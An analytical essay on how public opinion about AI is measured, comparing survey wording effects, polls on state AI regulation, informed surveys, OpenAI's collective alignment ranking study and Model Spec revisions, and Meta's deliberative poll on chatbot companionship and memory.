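Political scientists have long doubted that survey answers always reflect opinions people held before they were asked. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. The pattern looked like a minority with firm views and a majority answering almost at random. Converse later called such answers "non-attitudes". He thought people gave them because it seemed rude or foolish to have nothing to say to an interviewer.

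Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even among people with real opinions. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued instead that most people hold a mix of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind first. For example, a man may have read about a teenager harmed by a chatbot and also know that his widowed mother enjoys talking to one. He may want to ban companion chatbots if asked after three questions on child safety, but not if asked after three on loneliness. Each answer sincerely reflects some of what he thinks, but a developer would be wrong to treat either as his settled view.

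Surveys about AI seem especially prone to both problems because the subject is new to many people and the word covers many things. Pew's questionnaire asks respondents to name the first type of AI that comes to mind, and some will think of a chatbot and others of a robot or a search engine. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, uses this variety to explain why two large polls in 2025 seemed to disagree. When Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, Americans split almost evenly. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned.

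The answer options probably matter as well. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38% did. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, so about half the country was no more concerned than excited, which is close to what Ipsos found.

Pew's question gives steady results when its wording is held constant. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. This steadiness makes the question good for spotting change, such as the jump from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. However, the totals don't show whether individuals hold steady opinions. If as many people move from concern to excitement as move the other way, the percentage stays the same, and only repeated interviews with the same people would reveal the movement.

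### One issue, several majorities

Polls on state AI laws are the clearest recent example of results that depend on the question. In 2025 Congress considered stopping American states from regulating AI, and groups on both sides commissioned polls. TechNet, a technology-industry association that wants a single national policy, published *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the plan, published *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, published *The AI Safety Majority*. Annenberg, a university centre, was not campaigning on the issue.

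| Pollster | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy, or policies set by states | 76% national, 24% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose the moratorium on state regulation, or not sure | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | Let states act until Congress does, let them act indefinitely, or bar them | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% bar |
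| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Federal lead, state lead, or not sure | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

A lobbyist could cite the top row to argue that three-quarters of voters want Congress to override the states, and an opponent could cite the second row to argue that hardly anyone does. The third row suggests how both results can be accurate. Someone who wants states to act until Congress passes national rules would pick "national" in TechNet's poll and "oppose" in the institute's. Voters seem to reject blocking state laws with nothing to replace them, and neither of the two campaigning polls let them say so.

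Both groups polled again in November 2025. TechNet found 75% support for a single national policy, and the Institute for Family Studies again found that voters opposed the federal plan by about three to one. Each result can be repeated, but only by asking the same sort of question.

Offering a "not sure" option also matters. A third of Annenberg's respondents chose it, while TechNet's two figures add up to 100%. If Converse was right, many people with no view on how to divide power between Washington and the states will still pick a side when a poll doesn't let them answer "not sure".

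Some questions make one answer hard to refuse. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 86% of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children online, and 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth. Few parents would hesitate over that choice, and the question doesn't measure how much inconvenience to adults they would accept. The Utah poll sensibly had voters judge statements about AI without naming the speakers. But in one statement Pope Leo XIV asked AI's builders to show reverence for life, while in another the investor Marc Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created. The Pope's statement won by nearly three to one. A more modest statement in favour of AI would surely have done better than Andreessen's.

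Industry's allies make the same complaint about polls they dislike. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank wary of regulation, accused the firm Blue Rose Research of presenting a search for Democratic campaign messages as a neutral study of opinion about AI, citing the firm's last slide, on the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. That purpose doesn't make the firm's numbers false, but it is a good reason to check how the questions were worded. In a direct test of wording on another subject, Strength In Numbers found in 2026 that 45% of American adults favoured "amnesty" for undocumented immigrants, while 76% favoured a "path to citizenship" with conditions such as a background check.

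These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a phrase, as an experiment can, because they mix differences in wording with differences in sample and date. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people short articles about AI and questioned them before and after. Some read versions in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same content in mechanical language. Across 13 measures of opinion, the researchers found evidence of little or no difference on 12, and the last was inconclusive. After reading articles warning of catastrophe, a separate group of 97 people viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but their views on who is responsible for harm barely changed.

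The 815 participants came from a crowdsourcing site and aren't representative of the country, and the experiment varied what they read, not the survey questions. Still, the result fits Zaller's account, because the warnings gave people several new reasons to worry and the human-like verbs gave them none.

Researchers can also deliberately vary the questions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared pairs of hypothetical AI rules. A computer randomly set each rule's purpose (safety or innovation), its author (government or technology firms) and its reach (national or international). Across many pairs, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a rule's appeal. The result doesn't depend on a single phrase, and respondents have to choose between features when they may want both. The same design would suit companion chatbots, with age limits, disclosure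 and user freedom as the features, although the organiser would still decide which features to include.

### Surveys that brief people first

An informed survey tries to give people considerations on both sides before they answer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has run such surveys on AI since at least 2024, when Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus questioned 3,610 registered voters (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They call the method a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, then judge how convincing they find arguments for and against it. They then rate the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 (just tolerable) to 10, and finally say whether they favour or oppose it. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand, and the researchers check that someone with a high-school education could follow it.

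The 2025 survey, which took about 20 minutes, asked whether AI systems that make decisions on matters such as loans, hiring and medical cover should have to pass a test before release. Respondents weighed ten arguments. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing one. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests. Even so, 79% favoured testing. Some of this support was lukewarm, as 70% scored the proposal above 5 and 15% found it just tolerable. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation, concluded in a release from the program that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of AI without constraints.

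Support for testing had been 81% in 2024, so the overall result changed little over 17 months with largely the same briefing. But Republican support rose from 76% to 84%, while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%.

It is harder to tell whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions on the proposals before it. The best available comparison is with the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,509 adults who answered short questions on similar proposals without a briefing.

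| Proposal | In favour with briefing, 2025 | In favour without briefing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for AI that makes important decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human command | 74% | 79% |

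Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so a gap between them has to exceed roughly 4.2 points (√(3.0² + 2.9²)) before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the gaps on deepfake labels and the weapons treaty are that large, and in both cases support was lower among people who had read the arguments. The two surveys also described the treaty differently. The 2025 briefing said that a United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons, but the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), which sets out the short questions for the state and district surveys, does not mention this.

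The comparison's deeper flaw is that the researchers chose the 2026 questions because briefed respondents in both parties had already supported the proposals, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Any idea that sounded good at first but lost support under scrutiny would have been excluded, so the figures can't establish that briefings rarely matter. They do show that large majorities still supported four of the proposals after being given serious arguments against them. An ordinary poll can't show this, so a legislator has better grounds for citing those majorities. The exception is audits, on which the 2025 questionnaire gave no arguments either way.

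Much still depends on who writes the briefing. Before respondents to the 2025 survey saw any arguments, they read in the neutral background that testing AI would be similar to the tests the government requires for new drugs. That comparison is itself an argument for testing, and the first argument in favour repeated it. The questionnaire also put a supporting argument first for each proposal that came with arguments. Expert reviewers evidently accepted the text, and the effect on answers may be small. The researchers could measure it by giving half the sample a briefing without the drug comparison and with the arguments in reverse order.

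## Asking people to rank a model's answers

In a ranking task, people read a request that someone might send to a chatbot, compare several possible answers and put them in order from best to worst. This shows the developer which replies people prefer. From a survey, by contrast, a developer can learn that most people worry about dependency on AI, but still has to guess what that means for any particular reply.

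### Why developers show people conversations

People agree too easily on principles. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi says that few people would object to any of them and that they often conflict. Even with broad support for all five, OpenAI wouldn't know how ChatGPT should answer a lonely man who asks whether it loves him. People asked to rank an honest answer that may hurt him and a comforting one that may mislead him have to choose between them.

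People can also rank concrete replies without reading a long document. The Model Spec has dozens of sections at five levels of authority, and even careful readers can disagree about what a sentence in it permits. Most people who have used a chatbot can say which of two replies they prefer, and that is itself a preference about how the model should behave.

Participants who rank replies to an imaginary stranger have less reason to reward flattery than users who give thumbs-up ratings to replies addressed to them. But the participants also don't face the consequences of the advice.

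The drawback is that each ranking concerns a single conversation. A behaviour document has to cover millions of others, so someone has to infer a general rule from the rankings.

### What participants did in OpenAI's study

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI tried the whole process, from rankings to revised rules. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could write their reasons in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement biased the selection, and the pool doesn't represent the population of any country or the world.

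Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen in advance. Each prompt was a request from an imaginary user to the model. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers using the same data, explains that the prompts were based on twelve parts of the Model Spec on which reasonable people might differ, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one prompt, which requests a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and allows explicit language.

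Participants saw four replies to each prompt, ranked them and explained their choices. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, so someone who finished 20 prompts supplied 120. Participants also worked with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a reply. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

Far fewer than 1,000 people judged each conversation, about 17 on average in the cleaned data. Even if those 17 were a random sample, the margin of error on an even split would be about ±24 percentage points. The study therefore provides little evidence of what people want in the Santorini case alone, and has to rely on patterns that recur across many conversations.

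### What the 80% agreement measures

To compare participants' rankings with its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before it answers) instructed to rank the same replies by applying the Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

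The 80% figure depends on several things besides whether the public approves of the Model Spec. If agreement means ranking two replies in the same order, as Hitzig and colleagues measure it in their follow-up, choosing at random would score 50%. The figure also depends on the prompts. OpenAI picked contested subjects, and agreement would presumably be higher if it had included uncontroversial requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

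A more serious problem is that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how it read the Spec. If the model would have ranked the replies in nearly the same order without the Spec, much of the 80% agreement would reflect its training rather than the document. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies with no Spec, or with a deliberately bad one, and seeing how far agreement falls.

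A model did the ranking because testing possible new rules required hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than human experts could produce. The people responsible for the Model Spec, who know what they meant by it, did take part in the later review. OpenAI has published the participants' data, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with a different model and see which gaps remain.

### From disagreement to a proposed rule

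OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into changes to the text.

In the automated version, a reasoning model examined cases where the ranker's order differed from the participants', read the participants' reasons and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then ranked the replies again under the new wording, and the proposal was kept if the new order was closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran this on large batches of conversations to catch broad patterns, and on one conversation at a time to catch subtle ones. The two methods produced many of the same proposals.

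In the other version, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether each of the participants' written explanations supported each draft, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But the automated process could handle explanations from a million participants, which is more than anyone could read. However, a proposal can pass because GPT-5 Thinking happens to interpret the new wording helpfully, and another model might not. OpenAI also worries that the process may not be legitimate enough, because people find its many automated parts hard to interpret.

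### One ranking, two rules

A set of rankings often doesn't point to a particular rule, though both versions assume it does. In the earlier example, a lonely man who has talked to a chatbot every night for a month asks whether it loves him. Suppose every participant ranks these four invented replies in the same order, from A down to D.

| Reply | On its feelings | On other people |
|---|---|---|
| A | States that it is an AI and does not love anyone | Suggests that he ring a friend tonight |
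| B | Avoids the question | Mentions that friends can help too |
| C | Tells him it cares about him | Does not mention anyone else |
| D | Tells him it loves him | Tells him he needs nobody else |

One researcher concludes that the model should not claim to have feelings for a user, and another that it should encourage lonely users to turn to other people. Both rules produce the order A, B, C, D, which matches the participants on all six pairs. An automated process that keeps any rule that improves agreement with participants would accept either one.

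The rules can still conflict. On another evening the man mentions that friends have invited him out. Reply E tells him the model loves him and he should go and enjoy himself. Reply F tells him the model can't love anyone, but will be there all night if he would rather stay in. The rule about feelings favours F, and the rule about other people favours E.

Even if a million people ranked A to D in the same order, the two rules would still fit equally well, because honesty about feelings and encouragement to see friends increase together in those four replies. The organiser can fix this by adding replies like E and F, which separate the two. Survey researchers do the same when they vary the features of a hypothetical law independently. But the organiser has to think of both explanations beforehand, and there may be a third. For example, people might have preferred reply A because it was the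 shortest or the best written.

Even if we identify the right subject for a rule, a ranking doesn't show how broadly the rule should apply. Someone who ranks D last may think that no chatbot should ever talk like that, that it shouldn't unless the user has asked for it, or only that this man needed something else. Each of those views would call for a different level of authority in the Model Spec. A ranking also gives only an order, so a participant who dislikes all four replies still has to put one first.

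Rankings of this kind present a problem even when everyone agrees. When participants disagree, their rankings are also hard to combine, and majority rule can produce voting paradoxes.

### Whether reasons help

Rubrics ask people why they chose as they did. If participants give +9 to "does not claim to love the user" and +1 to "mentions friends", the researcher can tell which rule is closer to their view. Hitzig and colleagues argue for rubrics on the same grounds, noting that from rankings alone, one could credit a reply's success to its length, nuance, detail or confidence.

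The researchers also tested whether the criteria could predict which replies people would prefer. For 140 of the prompts, a language model rewrote the reply that participants had liked best, once to satisfy more of their criteria and once to make it more helpful and clear. Then 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, ranked the original and the two rewrites. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the higher-scoring reply ranked higher in about 75% of pairs.

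The stated reasons explain some of people's choices, since chance would give 50%. They explain the average much better than any one person's choices, as one would expect if people want different things. The test was also fairly demanding, because all three replies descended from the same favourite and some pairs must have been hard to tell apart. Even so, much individual choice remains unexplained, and a developer would be mistaken to read the criteria as a full account of why people chose.

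The criteria also have to be combined. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria included one that limited the answer to the advantages, without moral commentary, and another that had the model point out drawbacks for women. The researchers kept both in the full dataset. They also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which kept an instruction to mention gender equality and dropped the one limiting the answer to advantages. They acknowledge that the shorter version tends to reflect the dominant views in the group. Each criterion written by a participant had only one rating, the writer's own, because nobody else saw it.

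### What OpenAI changed

After drafting its proposals, OpenAI reviewed them internally and sorted them into clarifications, where participants' preferences matched the Spec's intent but its wording was loose, and changes of principle, where their preferences differed from that intent. The company warned that it would be less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority. Reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that don't appear in a single conversation. The researchers revised the wording by hand during the review.

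According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, OpenAI agreed to clarify that the model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor such content to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because it feared individualised political persuasion on a large scale. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

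The accepted wording appears almost unchanged in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In an example from the same section, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments for the other side and information relevant to his interests, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI set this limit because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

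A participant would see in that conversation a man asking for help with his own vote, and might reasonably prefer the reply that gave him exactly what he asked for. Nothing on the screen would suggest that a thousand other people were sending the same request about their neighbours. OpenAI was entitled to take those people into account, and its refusal looks right to the extent that the danger is real. But the participants never had the chance to consider the danger and answer again, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds. OpenAI has kept its position. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids users to produce individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one.

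OpenAI put off changing its rule on erotica. By OwnYourAI's account, a large share of participants supported allowing it for consenting adults, and the company was already inclined to agree, but it wanted more research and better safeguards first. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, the model was still not to write erotica outside contexts such as art, science and history. OpenAI also noted there that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024. OpenAI had thus learned of the demand through open feedback more than a year before the study. The study added evidence that the demand extended beyond people who had written in, although, as OpenAI points out, its participants had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance.

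OpenAI's later decisions had little visible connection with the study. When Altman announced erotica in October 2025, he presented it as treating adults like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) adds that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and that in tests before it shelved the plan, OpenAI had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. Public support may have made the idea easier to defend, but OpenAI dropped it because of technical problems and commercial priorities.

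Some smaller changes are harder to trace. In its release notes for 12 September 2025, about two weeks after the study came out, OpenAI credited the programme with several improvements to the Model Spec but did not list them. Two passages in the October version fit the findings closely. In one, an example about "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, the model should write a paragraph criticising the practice rather than refuse. Critiques of pseudoscience were one of the areas of disagreement. In the other, the model should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which is what the researcher had inferred from participants' answers. Either passage could also have come from other work at OpenAI on the same problems.

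The release notes for the next three revisions, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention the programme, though OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in it. When the company rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, it returned to open feedback by inviting the public to comment on the values and trade-offs, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that style should follow each user's preferences. That is a sensible limit on this kind of research. People don't need to agree on how long answers should be if each user can choose, but they do need a common rule on targeted political persuasion, because the rule protects people other than the chatbot's user.

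The study gives OpenAI only a limited mandate for the changes it made, because the company never showed participants the finished proposals. The results are specific, and OpenAI knows who took part, but it can't report that participants approved the clarification on political content, only that they preferred certain replies and that a model and some researchers judged that the new wording captured why. OpenAI could have gone back to participants, at little extra cost, with the draft rule, a few replies written under it and the main objection to it. It recognises that only this would establish what they thought of the changes.

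### Other ways of asking

Unlike OpenAI's design, which gave the organiser control of the agenda, the earlier PRISM dataset gave that control to participants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening messages, some on any subject they liked and others on values or controversial issues. They then scored the replies of up to four models and continued the conversation with the one they preferred. They also completed a questionnaire about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot in general.

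The models in PRISM are long out of date, but its findings about people remain useful. Participants with different backgrounds raised different subjects, and a model could move several places in the ranking depending on which region's participants scored it. A company that takes its ratings mainly from Americans is therefore making a choice about how its model behaves, even if unintentionally. Because participants could talk about what they liked, nearly every conversation was unique, so the researchers could not see how 17 people judged the same reply, as OpenAI could.

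Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' output. If a developer asks one model for four replies, it is likely to get four versions of the same outlook, and someone with a different outlook can only pick the least bad. The researchers therefore instructed models to write sets of replies that differed from one another, and used them to collect almost 200,000 comparisons. OpenAI took a similar precaution by generating replies from several points of view. In the example of the lonely man, varying the replies in this way would have made a reply like E more likely to appear from the start, but it would have separated the two rules only by luck.

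Moral graph elicitation asks what a person cares about before anyone writes a rule. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe this OpenAI-funded work in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* A participant reads a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and tells a chatbot interviewer how a model should respond. The interviewer keeps asking what the participant would pay attention to in making such a choice, until the two can write a short card describing the value behind the answer. Other participants then see pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other in that situation would become wiser. If enough agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a map for each kind of situation, with the most supported values at the end of the arrows.

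In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. About as many thought the final map was fair, even if their own value had not ranked first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest even though the organisers gave them no extra votes. These results are encouraging, but they measure only satisfaction with the process, and three requests are too few to tell whether the maps would be stable or would cover much of what a chatbot does. A language model also helped to word every card, which gave it some influence over what people appeared to value.

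The method could still uncover why a participant prefers a reply, which ranking would miss. In reply D, the chatbot tells the lonely man that it loves him. A ranking study would count a participant's choice of this reply as a vote for romantic chatbots. But if asked what mattered to him about it, the participant might say that the man should be able to talk about his loneliness without anyone making him feel ashamed. A developer can write a reply that allows this without claiming to love the man or telling him in the first sentence to ring a friend.

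## Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers the same questions before and after reading a briefing, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Participants in OpenAI's ranking study never heard the main objection to letting a chatbot tailor political messages to individuals. The University of Maryland's informed surveys did present objections, but people read them alone and couldn't ask anyone about them.

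A deliberative poll differs from an ordinary one in estimating what the public would think if everyone had a weekend to consider the matter, rather than what it thinks now. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* (2026).

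Some of the most detailed figures on AI come from a forum on chatbots that Meta held with the lab in October 2023. The chatbots of that time are obsolete, and some of the opinions may be too, but the forum is still a good example of how the method works and how much it can prove.

### From the first survey to the second

The forum took place online over one weekend in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, treat it as four separate polls, because the organisers recruited each national sample independently and people deliberated in their own language. Each poll followed the same steps:

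1. The polling company YouGov ran a baseline survey of adults on its opt-in panel and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions.
2. The organisers divided the people who said yes into a group they would invite and a control group they would not.
3. Participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with background and arguments for and against. An advisory committee had vetted the text.
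4. Participants met by video in groups of about ten. Software did the moderator's job: it managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't spoken, intervened if anyone was uncivil and moved the group through the proposals.
5. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all the groups.
6. Participants and controls both took the survey again.

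The result of the poll is the participants' second set of answers, along with the change from the first. Participants don't have to agree with one another, and unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't write recommendations.

The organisers need the control group because opinions can change for reasons other than the discussion. If a newspaper had exposed a chatbot company for selling private conversations that month, support for privacy rules would probably have risen even among people who never attended.

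### Who took part

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in the four countries, and 5,476 of them, about a third, were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. The 1,545 people who took part were 39% of those invited and 9% of those interviewed. In the control group, 1,108 people completed the second survey.

Participants therefore still selected themselves, though less strongly than people who write to a ministry. They answered an invitation to talk about AI, whereas commenters usually have a cause of their own. YouGov then weighted the sample by traits such as age, gender and education, but Chang and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the results apply to each country's general population. They checked whether participants held typical opinions by comparing them with the controls, who had also said they were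 interested. The comparison therefore can't show whether volunteers differ from the two-thirds of people who didn't want to take part. If the baseline survey asked everyone about the proposals, the lab could compare those two groups directly.

Participants may have differed from the general public in their chatbot use. About 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which looks high for a product less than a year old. Before the discussions, support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among American users than among American non-users. If the share of users in the American sample was 20 points too high, the poll would have overstated support for that proposal by 4 to 6 points. An error of that size could change the majority view only if opinion was closely divided.

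Another difficulty is that 74% of controls finished, compared with 39% of people invited to deliberate. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a second questionnaire, so the participants may have been keener or more open to persuasion than the controls. Medical researchers handle this by comparing everyone they offered a treatment with everyone they didn't, whether or not people took it. The lab couldn't do this because it sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended.

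Still, the two groups started out with similar opinions in three of the countries. Of 36 items, they differed significantly on three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but on 13 in Germany.

### What participants wanted from chatbots

People rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the share in favour of five of them.

| Proposal | US before | US after | Brazil after | Germany after | Spain after |
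|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not told | 44% | 34% | 30% | 25% | 38% |
| Use past conversations if the user is told | 67% | 75% | 78% | 74% | 84% |
| Use past conversations if the user is told and can see and delete them | 67% | 78% | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance | 68% | 73% | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Let informed users do as they like with chatbots, romance included | 37% | 37% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

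Large majorities of participants in four quite different countries accepted that a chatbot might remember past conversations, provided that it told them and let them delete the record. This result would be useful to a developer because it is specific enough to build.

The survey offered four options for when a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot: with every response, periodically, only when the user registers, or never. No option won a majority in any country. Before the discussions, Americans' most popular choice was a notice with every response, at 34%. Afterwards, 19% wanted that, while 37% preferred periodic reminders and 39% a single notice at registration. Participants may have realized during the discussions that constant notices would become tiresome.

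The absence of a majority is a little misleading because the options run from more notice to less, so the shares choosing them can be added up. More than nine in ten participants in every country wanted at least one notice, and about 56% of Americans still wanted more than one. A legislator could cite these results to support requiring disclosure and, more cautiously, reminders. The results would not help much in deciding how often reminders should appear. New York's law on companion chatbots requires one at least every three hours, while the survey gave the example of one every few questions.

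The results on romance are harder to use. About three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, and 37% or 38% wanted informed users to be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. These shares total more than 100%, so at least 9% to 16% of participants, depending on the country, must have supported both. The overlap was larger for a broader proposal to let users interact with chatbots in any legal way they want. In Brazil, 64% supported this and 78% supported the limit to friendship, so at least 42% supported both.

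These people may have been consistent, since someone could want friendship to be the default and also think that adults should be able to change it. But participants rated each proposal separately, so they could approve of both protection and freedom without saying which should take priority. The organisers did pose such a choice on another subject, whether people may use a chatbot to help with their human relationships without telling the other person. They put secrecy at one end of a single scale and disclosure at the other, and 63% of Americans favoured disclosure. A developer would have learned more from a similar scale for romantic chatbots than from the two separate ratings.

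Opinions about romance also differed greatly within countries. American men remained about 20 points more in favour than women of letting informed users do as they like. Before the discussions, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to several proposals on relationships and free use, and the gap shrank only a little afterwards. Deliberation may help people who disagree understand each other, but a company would still have to choose between their views or let users choose for themselves.

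### What the control group adds

Researchers use a calculation called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway:

effect = (participants' change) − (controls' change)

Among American participants, average support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (figures are rounded). Support also fell among the controls, who hadn't deliberated, from 5.14 to 4.77. Their drop of 0.37 points was nearly two-fifths as large as the participants' drop. Using unrounded figures, Chang and colleagues report that support fell by 0.595 points more among participants than among controls.

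The control group's opinions may have changed because of the news, or because the first survey got them thinking. Subtracting this change from the participants' change assumes that the participants' opinions would have changed by the same amount if they had stayed at home. That assumption is reasonable if the groups were alike to begin with, and less so if the people who attended were unusually interested.

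The same calculation gives varied results on other proposals put to Americans.

| Proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | +0.52 | +0.01 | +0.51 | Yes |
| Keep an entertaining chatbot to its role | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.28 | No |
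| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.42 | No |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.25 | No |
| Let informed users do as they like, romance included | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.11 | No |

The third row shows why controls matter. Support for keeping an entertaining chatbot to its role rose from 43% to 58% of American participants. The controls' average rating rose about half as much as the participants' did, and the remaining difference could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that deliberation created the majority.

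A large part of that rise probably came from people who had first answered "do not know", whose share fell from 24% to 13%. That answer became rarer on almost every proposal. On chat history that users can see and delete, for example, it fell from 10.6% to 2.5% of Americans. This drop is one of the clearest changes in the forum, and it makes the second survey a better guide to what people want. But when undecided people make up their minds, support can rise without anyone being persuaded to drop an earlier view. Chang and colleagues also compare only average ratings with the control group's, so it isn't clear how many people would have chosen an answer just because they were seeing the question again.

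Even a significant effect can be misleading if the two groups started far apart. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 0.60 points more among participants than among controls. Participants' support rose from 3.77 to 4.31 but remained below that of the controls, which went from 4.83 to 4.76. If chance had made the participants' first ratings unusually low, their second ratings would have tended to rise even without a discussion. This effect, called regression to the mean, could account for some of the German result.

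### How far deliberation changed minds

Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons (36 items in each of four countries) and found 30 statistically significant effects: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. They counted an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of the 144 comparisons would still have counted as significant.

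Thirty significant effects is well above the seven expected by chance, so the weekend did change some opinions. The American result alone is weaker evidence, because chance would produce about two significant effects among 36 items and, if the items were independent, four or more about one time in ten.

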